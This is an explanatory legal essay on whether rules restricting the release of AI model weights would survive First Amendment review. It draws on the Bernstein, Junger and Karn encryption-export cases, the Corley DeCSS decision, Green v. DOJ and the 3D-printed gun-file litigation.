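# Encryption export cases, Corley and 3D-printed gun files as precedents for regulating AI model weights

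## Model weights, the rules on them, and how courts test laws that touch speech

Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model outputs. A developer can publish them as a file, and anyone who downloads it can run and alter the model. U.S. lawmakers and officials have proposed rules on publishing weights. Opponents argue that publishing a computer file is speech, so the First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech", limits how the government can regulate it. Courts have considered this argument before, in the 1990s over encryption software, in 2001 over a program that unlocked DVDs, and since 2013 over files for printing guns. None of those cases concerned AI, but lawyers on both sides of the debate over weights now rely on them.

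### What weights are and how people run them

Most current AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection. During training, software feeds the network an example, measures how far its output misses the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People choose the data, design the network and write the training software, but that software,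 not a person, sets the weights.

The finished weights file does nothing by itself. The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, divides an AI system into four parts: the input, the output, the weights, and the algorithms that use the weights to turn the input into the output. When a user types a question, one algorithm uses some of the weights to turn the words into numbers. Another uses the rest of the weights to perform a long series of arithmetic operations on those numbers, producing a set of probable outputs, and a third turns these into readable text. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) lists what one group of researchers used to run Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, and several others: the programming language Python, three software packages, and Nvidia's data-centre chips. All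 of these come separately from the weights.

Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights. At the usual precision, each takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the file is about 140 gigabytes. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) gives the same rule of thumb of 2 gigabytes per billion weights. Running the model takes somewhat more memory than storing it. With the 25% margin that *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) adds, it needs 175 gigabytes, which is too much for a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Users can shrink the file by rounding each weight. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the 140 gigabytes become 35. Rounding has also made much larger models portable. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a model of about 748 billion weights on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. The file takes up about 362 gigabytes of disk, just under half a byte per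 weight.

### Weights, source code and object code

The older cases concern programs, and the judges in them distinguish source code from object code. Source code is the text a programmer writes in a language such as Python or JavaScript, and trained people can read it. Object code is the same program translated into the form a machine runs. Judge Krause (2026) describes object code as meant for computers to read, not humans, in *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a gun-file decision of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit.

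Weights are not exactly like source code or object code. They are as hard to read as object code, but object code is translated from a text that somebody wrote, and weights are not. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) printed the source code of a toy model next to a block of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it by computer. Object code consists of instructions that a machine carries out, while weights are numbers that other instructions operate on, so Paradis classes weights as data. Rozenshtein regards them as part of the instructions, because people use them mainly to make a machine do something. This disagreement contributes to a larger dispute over whether weights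 express anything.

### Open-weight release and access through a company's servers

A developer can let the public use a model without releasing its weights, by keeping them on its own servers and taking users' questions through a website or a programming interface (API). Most people use AI this way, as Rozenshtein notes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In an open-weight release, the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires a description of the model's design and enough code to run it. The term implies less openness than "open source" does in ordinary software. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that a release can count as open-weight even if the developer withholds the training data and training code.

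For a regulator, the difference is who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own machines can filter out harmful requests, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. The filters are often separate software, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Downloaders can also train the model further on their own data. The developer cannot recall copies once they have spread, which is why so much of the legal argument concerns the period before release.

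### The kinds of rule at issue

Governments could regulate weights in several ways, and the constitutional questions differ from one to the next.

- A ban on publishing makes it unlawful to distribute a file, as New Jersey did in 2018 for files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient in the state is a registered or licensed manufacturer.
- A licence rule forbids release until an agency has approved it.
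- A testing or protocol duty leaves the decision to release with the developer but requires it to test the model for dangerous abilities beforehand, or to write and follow a safety plan.
- A duty to secure weights requires a developer to guard unreleased weights against theft.
- Hosting liability makes a website answerable for files that its users upload.

Mark and Scher (2025) develop the licence rule in the most detail in *Governing AI R&D*. They compare it to how American agencies certify aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, and would apply it to training and API access as well as to the release of weights. Export controls are the federal rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. They can have the same effect on a publisher, because posting a file online can count as sending it abroad.

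### The order of a First Amendment case

A court must decide whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all before asking whether a law goes too far. Lawyers call this first question coverage and distinguish it from protection, which is the result after the court has tested the particular law. The philosopher Frederick Schauer, whom Krause quotes, wrote in 1982 that an act covered by a right has a claim to be considered but will not always win. The person who wants to perform the act must show coverage, at least where the act is conduct rather than plain speech. A challenger who fails to show it loses almost automatically, because the law then needs only a reasonable relation to a legitimate government interest, a lenient test called rational-basis review. Judges also apply this test to laws that restrict only speech in a few categories, such as obscenity, that the Supreme Court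 treats as unprotected.

If the First Amendment does apply, the level of scrutiny usually depends on why the law reaches the speech. A content-based law applies because of the speech's topic or message, and normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of serving it. A content-neutral law applies for some other reason, such as the time, place or manner of the speech, and normally faces intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. When a law aimed mainly at conduct incidentally burdens some speech, the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to rational-basis review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme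 Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025).

The Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) shows how much can depend on the choice of test. Texas had required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law because Texas had a less restrictive option, encouraging parents to install filtering software. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and upheld the law. The Supreme Court also upheld it, six to three, but applied intermediate scrutiny. The argument about filters no longer mattered, since intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means. Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because she considered the law a direct regulation of speech, triggered by a website's content. The main dispute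 in a case can therefore be whether the law is content-based.

Many of the code cases use a version of intermediate scrutiny from the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The test applies to acts that combine speech with something else. A law passes if it is within the government's constitutional power, it furthers an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and its incidental limit on speech is no greater than that interest requires. Courts have since read the last requirement loosely, as the Texas case illustrates.

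A law or order that stops people from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards, is a prior restraint, and courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher say that the government can justify a direct prohibition on publishing only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They distinguish such prohibitions from administrative prior restraints, which require an agency's permission before publication. They expect courts to accept a licence rule for AI models as long as its procedures protect the applicant, although American judges have often distrusted laws of this type. Prior restraint doctrine applies to a rule against releasing weights only if weights are speech.

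### Which decisions bind which courts

Federal cases begin in district courts, can be appealed to one of thirteen courts of appeals, and in rare instances reach the Supreme Court. Twelve of the appeals courts each cover a region called a circuit. The Third Circuit, for example, includes New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. A Supreme Court decision on a question of federal law binds every court in the country. A published appeals court decision binds only the district courts in its circuit and later panels of the same court. Other courts may treat it as persuasive authority, which they can follow if they find the reasoning good or reject. Only a decision's holding, the part needed to decide the case, is binding. Its other remarks, called dicta, can be persuasive.

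Krause's opinion is a good example of how judges use persuasive authority. Krause reviews three older decisions on code from other circuits, agrees with them that the First Amendment can cover code, and rejects an analogy that one of them relied on. Krause calls another "illuminating" even though the court that issued it later withdrew it, leaving it with no legal force anywhere.

When federal appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may take a case to settle the question. It took *O'Brien* partly for that reason, after one appeals court had struck down the draft-card law and two others had upheld it. Defense Distributed (2026), the publisher of the gun files, now alleges a similar split over code. In its August 2026 petition, it asks the Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates, or only code that shows further signs of expressiveness. The Court told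 New Jersey to respond in September, according to a gun-rights news site (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The petition is still pending as of December 2026, and a request for a response does not mean that the Court will hear the case.

### Four positions

Lawyers who argue about weights draw on these decisions for four positions. Those who rely on the encryption cases, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, hold that programmers exchange ideas in code, so a government that requires a licence to publish it is practising censorship. *Corley*, the DVD case, supports a middle view that code is speech, but the law may restrict what it makes a computer do if the restriction passes intermediate scrutiny. The Third Circuit's 2026 gun-file decision gives governments more room because it places purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, outside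 the First Amendment. The fourth position, drawn from cases about instructions for crimes including tax evasion, drug-making and murder for hire, is that a person who supplies such instructions cannot claim the amendment's protection merely because they take the form of words or code.

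## Bernstein and Junger, and the view that licensing code is censorship

The view that requiring a licence to publish code is censorship comes from lawsuits of the 1990s over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Governments and armed forces kept encryption largely to themselves until about the late 1970s, when it grew into a civilian branch of applied mathematics. By the 1990s people were using it to protect data sent over the internet. Federal officials feared that hostile governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would also use it, leaving American intelligence agencies unable to read their messages, so they required a licence to send encryption software abroad. Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, who each wanted to distribute encryption code, sued.

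### Code as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed encryption exports under its arms-export regulations. Its list of munitions included tanks, body armour, radar systems and software that could keep information secret. Judge Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, describes how the department applied the list to two copies of the same code. In February 1994 Karn asked whether he needed a licence to export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints source code for several encryption methods. The department replied within three weeks that its rules did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the code from the book, and the department classified it as a "defense article". Officials reasoned that a disk can go straight into a computer. A reader of the book had to type or scan the code before running it, which Karn accepted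 took more time and effort.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which wrote the exemption for print into its own regulations. The department reserved a right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan. Judge Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) explains that these regulations were much stricter for encryption than for other software. Posting an encryption program on a website counted as exporting it unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Other software needed no licence if it was already public, came out of fundamental research or was available from foreign sources, but these exemptions did not cover encryption software.

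In *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment*, the law professor Robert Post (2000) inferred from the exemption for print that officials must have been trying partly to respect the First Amendment. If they had cared only about keeping the information in the code from foreigners, they would have controlled books as well. Post thought they had drawn the line in the wrong place, because the First Amendment plainly covers an article about encryption code in *Scientific American*, and the article cannot lose that coverage when somebody scans it and posts it online.

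Karn lost. Judge Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the source code on the disk together with its comments, which are written for human readers. He remarked in a footnote that source code is merely a means of commanding a computer. He then applied the *O'Brien* test and found the rule content-neutral, because officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from encoding their messages, not to suppress any idea in the code. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to examine it. When a court applies *O'Brien* this way, a publisher gains little from the assumption that code is speech, because the government never has to show that its rule works. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had changed.

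### Snuffle

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He built it around a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a usually shorter output that nobody can turn back into the input. Snuffle encrypted text one character at a time, so people could use it in a live conversation. Bernstein described the method in an academic paper with equations and in two C programs that together filled fewer than four printed pages. He later restated the programs as instructions in English.

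Bernstein also used Snuffle to make a political point. The State Department controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, which he thought absurd because anyone could build an encryption program from a published hash function. His code showed how to do this but left out the hash function. To encrypt anything with Snuffle, a user first had to add one and compile the result, which means using another program to translate it into object code.

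Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. Officials answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the paper, the programs and the English instructions. They exchanged letters at length without settling how far the rules went, and he sued. In June 1995, during the lawsuit, the department said that its rules did not restrict the paper after all.

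The district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996. It held that source code is as much a language as mathematical or musical notation. It extended this to object code because, in a line Rozenshtein quotes, the object program "still contains the text of the source program". Bernstein had written only source code, so the case did not require a ruling on object code. Rozenshtein considers the extension a mistake, because programmers seldom read object code to learn how a program works. In 1997 the same judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, found the new Commerce regulations unconstitutional as well, partly because they treated encryption differently from other software.

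### The Ninth Circuit's two steps

A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the 1997 ruling in May 1999 by two votes to one. The opinion lost its legal force that September, when Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case. It is still the most developed judicial argument for treating a licensing requirement for code as censorship.

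Fletcher, who wrote for the majority, first had to decide whether source code is expression. Cryptographers and computer scientists supplied the evidence, which the government did not dispute. Harold Abelson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the example of square roots. A reader who knows the definition knows what the square root of 10 is, but not how to find it. One way to find it, attributed to Heron of Alexandria, is to guess a number, divide 10 by the guess, average the guess with the result, and repeat until the answer is close enough. A guess of 3 gives 3.17 after one round, and the square of 3.17 is about 10.05. Abelson then wrote the same method in a few lines of a programming language. Much of computer science is writing down such procedures exactly. Exactness matters especially in cryptography, where a small detail can make an encryption method fail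 and other researchers can compile the code and try to break it.

On this evidence Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. If the government required mathematicians to obtain a licence before publishing equations, courts would readily recognise a prior restraint, even if the author could have used plain English instead. Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without graphs, but that does not entitle officials to review every work of economics that contains one. Michael Froomkin (1999) made the same point the day after the ruling in *Statement on the Bernstein decision*, arguing that people do not give up First Amendment protection by communicating in a specialised language.

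The government answered that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without telling the user anything. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it, and that programmers also write it for people to read. She added that if function settled the matter, the Supreme Court should have begun *O'Brien* by asking whether the burning draft card had kept the defendant warm. Her more important reply was that if "one drop" of function were enough to remove protection, the government could license ordinary speech as soon as computers obeyed spoken commands, which she expected to happen soon. Computers now do this routinely, which makes her example stronger than it was in 1999.

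Having found that the code was expression, Fletcher examined the licensing rules. They allowed officials to refuse a licence whenever they judged an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", but set no criteria for that judgement. Fletcher considered this little better than having no standard. The Supreme Court had considered a similar power in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), where a mayor could refuse permits for newspaper racks on public interest grounds. Under *Lakewood*, a person may challenge such a law as written, known as a facial challenge, without first applying for a licence. They may do so if the law gives officials substantial power to discriminate against speech or speakers they dislike, and is closely enough connected to expression to create a real risk of censorship.

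The risk exists even if officials never abuse their power, because people who depend on their goodwill censor themselves. Fletcher cited a 1996 report by the National Research Council, in which software vendors said they had good reason to keep quiet about their dissatisfaction with export licensing. Building permits also give officials some power over a newspaper that wants to build a printing plant, but only occasionally, whereas the encryption rules applied directly and regularly to scientific publication.

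Fletcher then tested the procedure against *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case. Under *Freedman*, a licensing scheme for speech can be constitutional if the restraint lasts only for a short, fixed time, a court can promptly review a refusal, and the censor has to go to court and prove its case. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. The regulations therefore failed on both time and judicial review. Fletcher did not need to decide whether the government also had to start the court case, a point on which Supreme Court justices had disagreed.

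Karn's argument had failed because Richey asked why the government restricted the code and accepted its answer. All three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel agreed that the government's purpose was irrelevant to the prior-restraint analysis. The government can sometimes impose a content-neutral ban on a manner of speaking, but it cannot give an official unlimited discretion over who may speak that way. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would cause the kind of immediate and irreparable harm that can justify a prior restraint.

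Fletcher emphasised that the holding was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the panel took no position on object code because the case contained no evidence that cryptographers use it to express anything. The panel also left open whether the regulations were content-based.

### Bright's concurrence and Nelson's dissent

Judge Bright cast the second vote needed for a majority and agreed with Fletcher that programmers communicate in source code. In a short concurrence, however, he also accepted a good part of the opposing argument, that source code controls computers and "in that regard" has no claim to protection. He suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

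Judge Nelson made that argument in full in his dissent. Engineers write source code because writing object code by hand would be enormously slow, and they can convert source code to object code with a few keystrokes. Nelson therefore saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. Most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code, which few of them could understand. In his view, exporting it is therefore conduct, unlike picketing or handing out leaflets, which people commonly do to express something. The Commerce regulations also covered encryption hardware and did not restrict printed articles, which Nelson took as a sign that officials were not trying to suppress ideas.

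Nelson nevertheless agreed that Bernstein used code to express scientific ideas, and would have let him argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work. The judges disagreed about whether he could get the whole licensing scheme struck down. Fletcher answered that the government had produced no evidence that expressive uses of source code were rare. The government had also made clear that it would control encryption software solely for what it does, whatever ideas the exporter meant to convey. Fletcher had the stronger argument on the evidence before the panel, but Nelson's claim that expressive uses are rare is plausible, and a government that documented it in a later case could get a different result.

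### Junger and source code in general

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post online encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, a web page on the case, he also worried that the export rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to the class. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him the rules covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, code included, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained any of the covered programs.

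A district judge in Ohio ruled for the government in 1998, reasoning that encryption source code is "inherently functional" and no different from hardware that does the same job. Nelson relied on this decision the following year. When the Ohio case was appealed, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) filed a brief arguing that the First Amendment protects such code, most clearly when scholars use it to communicate about their research.

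The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, unanimously reversed the decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) began with the Supreme Court's principle that the First Amendment fully protects ideas with even the slightest social importance, including scientific ones. Citing *O'Brien*, Martin added that the amendment also reaches acts that are partly functional. Martin then cited the Court's statement that it shields Jackson Pollock's paintings, Arnold Schoenberg's music and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. Most people cannot read a musical score, Martin reasoned, but musicians use scores to communicate, as programmers use source code. Because source code is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming, Martin held that the First Amendment protects it. "Protects" here means what lawyers now call coverage, since Martin went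 on to say that the government might still be able to restrict the code. What code can make a computer do matters only later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it.

For that stage, Martin described intermediate scrutiny and accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. But the government must show that the harms it fears "are real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule will reduce them directly and materially. The evidence so far did not settle this, so Martin returned the case to the district court, which first had to decide whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge, because the Commerce Department had relaxed its regulations in January 2000.

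*Junger* extends First Amendment coverage to more code than *Bernstein* does. Judge Fletcher's conclusion in *Bernstein* concerned encryption source code as cryptographers use it, and she relied on detailed evidence about their field. Judge Martin's in *Junger* applies to computer source code in general, though he gave only a few paragraphs of reasoning for it. The Third Circuit declined to go that far in its 2026 gun-file decision.

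Once code counts as speech, *Junger* gives a publisher less protection than *Bernstein* does. Under Fletcher's analysis, no security interest short of an immediate catastrophe could have saved the Commerce licence, because the problems were the officials' discretion and the lack of deadlines. Under Martin's test, good evidence of a threat to national security could save it. Martin's version of intermediate scrutiny is still more demanding than Richey's, which let the government win without showing that its rule would accomplish anything. The two appeals courts did not contradict each other, because Martin never ruled on whether the licence was a prior restraint. A publisher challenging a licence today would cite *Junger* to show that code is speech, and then rely on *Bernstein* to explain what is wrong with the licence.

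### Kerr's objection and the replies

The law professor Orin Kerr attacked the reasoning in *Junger* soon after the decision, in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes with approval. Kerr imagines someone who has designed a new padlock and wants to explain how it works. The best way is to give the other person one to take apart. By the court's reasoning, the lock is then an expressive means of exchanging ideas about locks. Similarly, robbing a bank is the most instructive lesson in how to rob one. Everything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough, the First Amendment would cover every act and the distinction between speech and conduct would disappear.

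One reply is that programmers write source code in a language. Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, argued that the First Amendment should presumptively cover any act by which a speaker tries to make someone understand something through the conventional meaning of what is said. A line of C has a conventional meaning that a trained reader can understand without running it, while a padlock or a robbery has none. Tien's definition would therefore preserve Martin's general rule for source code. Post, however, points out that the definition also fits contracts and warning labels, and courts routinely enforce contracts and require warnings without considering the First Amendment.

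Post was not answering Kerr, but his theory gives defenders of the two decisions a better reply. He argues that courts should look at how people use code, not at what kind of thing it is. The First Amendment covers media through which people exchange ideas, such as books, films and scientific journals. When a researcher publishes source code as part of a public discussion, in print or online, the code belongs to such a medium. When a company sells a disk that goes straight into the customer's computer, nobody discusses the code, and a rule on the disk looks like a rule on hardware. A bank robbery, like the disk, is not part of a public discussion, so the First Amendment can cover Bernstein's publication without covering robbery.

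In *Constitutional Law* (2001), a comment on *Junger*, Jeanne Fromer reached a similar result by a different test. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), the Supreme Court protected a man who had hung an American flag upside down with a peace symbol on it. The Court asked whether he intended to convey a particular message and whether people who saw the flag were likely to understand it. Fromer thought Junger's code passed this test. Junger wrote it to teach students, and most other people who downloaded it would have been programmers, since anyone who only wanted to encrypt messages could get a ready-made program more easily. She thought code that a website sends to a browser to run automatically would fail, because nobody is supposed to read it. She therefore considered Martin's ruling too sweeping.

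Snuffle also fits Kerr's examples poorly. People can study a padlock to learn about that padlock, but Bernstein used Snuffle to support a general claim about hash functions and to criticize the export rules. As published, the code could not encrypt anything.

These replies defend the outcomes for Bernstein and Junger, but Post and Fromer give up Martin's rule that the First Amendment covers source code as such. Their arguments also make it harder to challenge a licensing law as a whole. Fromer thought that most source code would fail the *Spence* test, and therefore doubted that a facial challenge to a law on source code could succeed. Post admitted that his distinction between discussing code and using it would be harder to write into regulations than the line between paper and disk. He also allowed that the First Amendment might cover some code that people merely use. A law requiring a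 licence to use a film projector, for example, would affect which films people could see, so courts would examine it under the First Amendment even though a projector expresses nothing. Encryption software might qualify for a similar reason if people needed it, like an envelope, to communicate in private.

### What a licence for releasing weights would need

If weights were like source code, a law requiring an agency's approval before their release would need to set out specific grounds for refusal to survive Fletcher's analysis. A defined result on a test for dangerous abilities could be one such ground, but a general power to refuse whenever release seemed contrary to national security would not be specific enough. Every stage would need a firm deadline, including internal appeals and any referral to the President, and a developer who was refused would need prompt access to a court. The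 agency might also have to start the court case itself and carry the burden of proof. Without such safeguards, the government would have to prove that publishing the weights would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. A court that applied intermediate scrutiny as Martin described it would also want evidence that the danger was real and that the licence would materially reduce it. The government would then have to answer the objection that Richey refused to consider in Karn's case, that people abroad can already get much the same thing elsewhere.

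## Corley, and the view that the law may restrict what code does

Bernstein and Junger challenged a requirement to get a licence, which officials could grant or refuse. The next major case on code, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), concerned a flat ban in copyright law on distributing tools that unlock digital films, music and books. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, agreed that code is speech but upheld the ban because it restricted what a program could make a computer do. Lawyers who take the middle view on model weights rely on this decision.

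### DeCSS and the lawsuit

Film studios were slow to sell films in digital form because anyone can make a nearly perfect copy of a digital file. In 1996, with help from electronics and computer companies, they developed the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted films on DVDs. A player needed secret numbers called player keys to show an encrypted film. The studios gave these keys to manufacturers who agreed to keep them confidential and to stop their players from sending films to a recording device such as a hard drive.

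Congress added legal protection in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). One provision forbids getting around a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Another makes it illegal to offer, provide or otherwise "traffic in" tools for doing so. This second ban covers any tool that is designed mainly to defeat such locks, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by its distributor for that purpose.

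In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the player keys from a licensed DVD player. He apparently wanted to build a DVD player for Linux, an operating system that no licensed player supported. He wrote DeCSS, a Windows program that removed the encryption from a DVD and saved the film as an ordinary file. Users could then shrink the file with free software and send it over the internet. Sending the file over a fast university network took between three minutes and six hours. Johansen posted only the object code, but within months people were widely sharing the source code too.

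Eric Corley had published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* since 1984. In November 1999 he put an article on its website about how CSS had been cracked and how the studios were trying to shut down sites that carried DeCSS. He attached the program in source and object code. At trial he said that journalists have to show their evidence, and that leaving the code out would have been like writing about a picture without printing it. Hundreds of other sites posted DeCSS around that time. Eight studios sued him in January 2000.

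Judge Lewis Kaplan first ordered Corley to take the program down until the trial. Corley obeyed, but linked to other sites that had it and urged more people to post it. Kaplan tried the case without a jury, and in August 2000 he permanently barred Corley and his company from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. Kaplan had only indirect evidence that people were using DeCSS for piracy, such as a sharp rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs, but he considered the threat real. He knew the program was already widely available online and hoped his order would deter others. Corley appealed, with Bernstein's former lawyer Lee Tien on his legal team.

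### Why the program is speech

Judge Newman, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, began with much the same premise as Martin in *Junger*. A novel written in ones and zeros would be as much speech as one in English or Sanskrit, because the First Amendment does not depend on how many people can read a text. Most programs are instructions to a machine, but a recipe is still speech even though following it requires an oven. Newman held that instructions are speech if they convey information that a person can understand. Programmers learn how to make a computer do something by reading a program, and they almost inevitably use code to explain their ideas to one another.

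Newman also applied this to object code, a question Fletcher had left open for lack of evidence. Undisputed evidence in Corley's case showed that experienced programmers can read object code and often do. Newman rejected Kerr's comparison of a program to a padlock, because a padlock doesn't convey information in a notation that people understand. Kerr feared that most programs would then count as speech, but Newman saw that as no reason to deny them First Amendment coverage. He allowed a rare exception, from an earlier case about trading software, for instructions that people carry out without thinking.

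### Functional capability

The Second Circuit refused to treat code exactly like a blueprint or a recipe, as Corley wanted. A blueprint has no effect until somebody understands it, decides to build and does the work, whereas code can make a computer carry out a task and send the results around the world after "a single click of a mouse". Newman therefore divided a program into a speech element (the information it gives a reader) and a nonspeech element (its functional capability, or what it can make a computer do).

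This division determined the level of scrutiny. Newman found that the government could justify the ban without referring to anything DeCSS tells a reader. The DMCA covered DeCSS only because the program could make a computer unlock DVDs, and it would have applied even if nobody could read the program. Newman compared it to a law against trafficking in keys that open jail cells, which would apply to a key with a slogan on it because the key opens cells. The ban was therefore content-neutral and faced intermediate scrutiny.

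### The click of a mouse

Somebody still had to run DeCSS before it did anything. Harold Abelson, the professor whose square-root example had helped Bernstein, joined other supporters of Corley in writing that code is "as passive as a cake recipe" until a person uses it. On that view, the user causes the harm, and the government should punish the user instead of the publisher.

Kaplan had accepted part of this argument. He agreed that when judges talk about a program's function, they are talking about the harm people may do with it, so he asked how directly publication leads to that harm. In a passage that Newman quoted at length, Kaplan wrote that once a program that defeats a security system is available, the only rational assumption is that people will use it. A book pirate once needed a printing press, and a publisher could trace the copies to the press and shut it down. By contrast,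 everyone who received DeCSS could copy films perfectly and pass on both the films and the program, so piracy could grow exponentially with no single source to shut down. Kaplan concluded that the link between publication and harm was close enough to justify choosing the level of scrutiny by function.

This argument depends partly on how little effort it takes to click, but also on evidence that many recipients will misuse the program, that they need not understand it, and that nobody can stop the copying once it starts. Kaplan limited his conclusion to programs that defeat access controls. Newman wrote about computer code in general, although he said he was deciding only what the case required. A government that wants to extend the reasoning to another kind of file would be safer if it proved similar facts about that file.

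### Why Congress did not need the least restrictive means

The Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films, unrelated to suppressing expression. It then considered whether the ban burdened substantially more speech than necessary. Newman acknowledged that the ban stopped Corley from communicating through the program, but Corley had not suggested a less restrictive way to prevent instant worldwide distribution of the working program. Congress could have relied on punishing people who unlock DVDs illegally. The ban might have failed strict scrutiny because of that alternative, but a content-neutral law does not have to use the least restrictive means.

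In a brief, the law professors Yochai Benkler and Lawrence Lessig proposed another alternative for films, similar to a 1992 law that required digital audio tape recorders to allow a single copy of a recording but block copies of the copy. Newman replied in a footnote that Corley had presented no evidence that this was currently feasible for DVDs and the internet. Even if the government has the burden of proof, he wrote, a challenger must produce enough evidence of a less intrusive technology to create a factual dispute. A publisher that proves code is speech can therefore still lose if it has no evidence that a less intrusive technology would work.

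Corley also argued that the ban eliminated fair use, the part of copyright law that lets people quote works for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Newman answered that fair use does not guarantee the best method of copying, and that a student who wants a clip can film the screen with a camcorder, though the copy will be worse.

The opinion is weakest on whether the order would accomplish anything. Newman wrote that it plainly served the government's interest, but in applying the test he did not discuss the hundreds of other sites that had posted DeCSS. Martin's version of intermediate scrutiny in *Junger*, which requires a rule to reduce real harm directly and materially, would have made those sites harder to ignore. A few weeks earlier, a California appeals court had refused on First Amendment grounds to order a website to remove DeCSS under trade-secret law. Newman declined to follow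 that decision. California's Supreme Court reversed it in 2003 and, like Newman, treated such an order as content-neutral.

### Green v. Department of Justice

*Corley* remained the only appeals court decision squarely on the constitutionality of the DMCA until two engineers challenged the law in Washington. Matthew Green, a computer science professor at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish an academic book on security research with examples of code that bypasses digital locks. Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to publish the code for NeTVCR and sell the device, which would defeat the encryption on high-definition video streams so that people could save and edit them. They sued in 2016, and the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled against them twice.

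Judge Tatel wrote the first opinion, *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (FindLaw), in December 2022. The government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, so Tatel turned to whether the DMCA is content-based. He adopted Newman's reasoning that it is not, because Congress targeted circumvention and the tools for it, regardless of what a reader might learn from the code. Huang's device would have let people record almost anything a modern television can display, and Tatel held that the law "easily survives" intermediate scrutiny.

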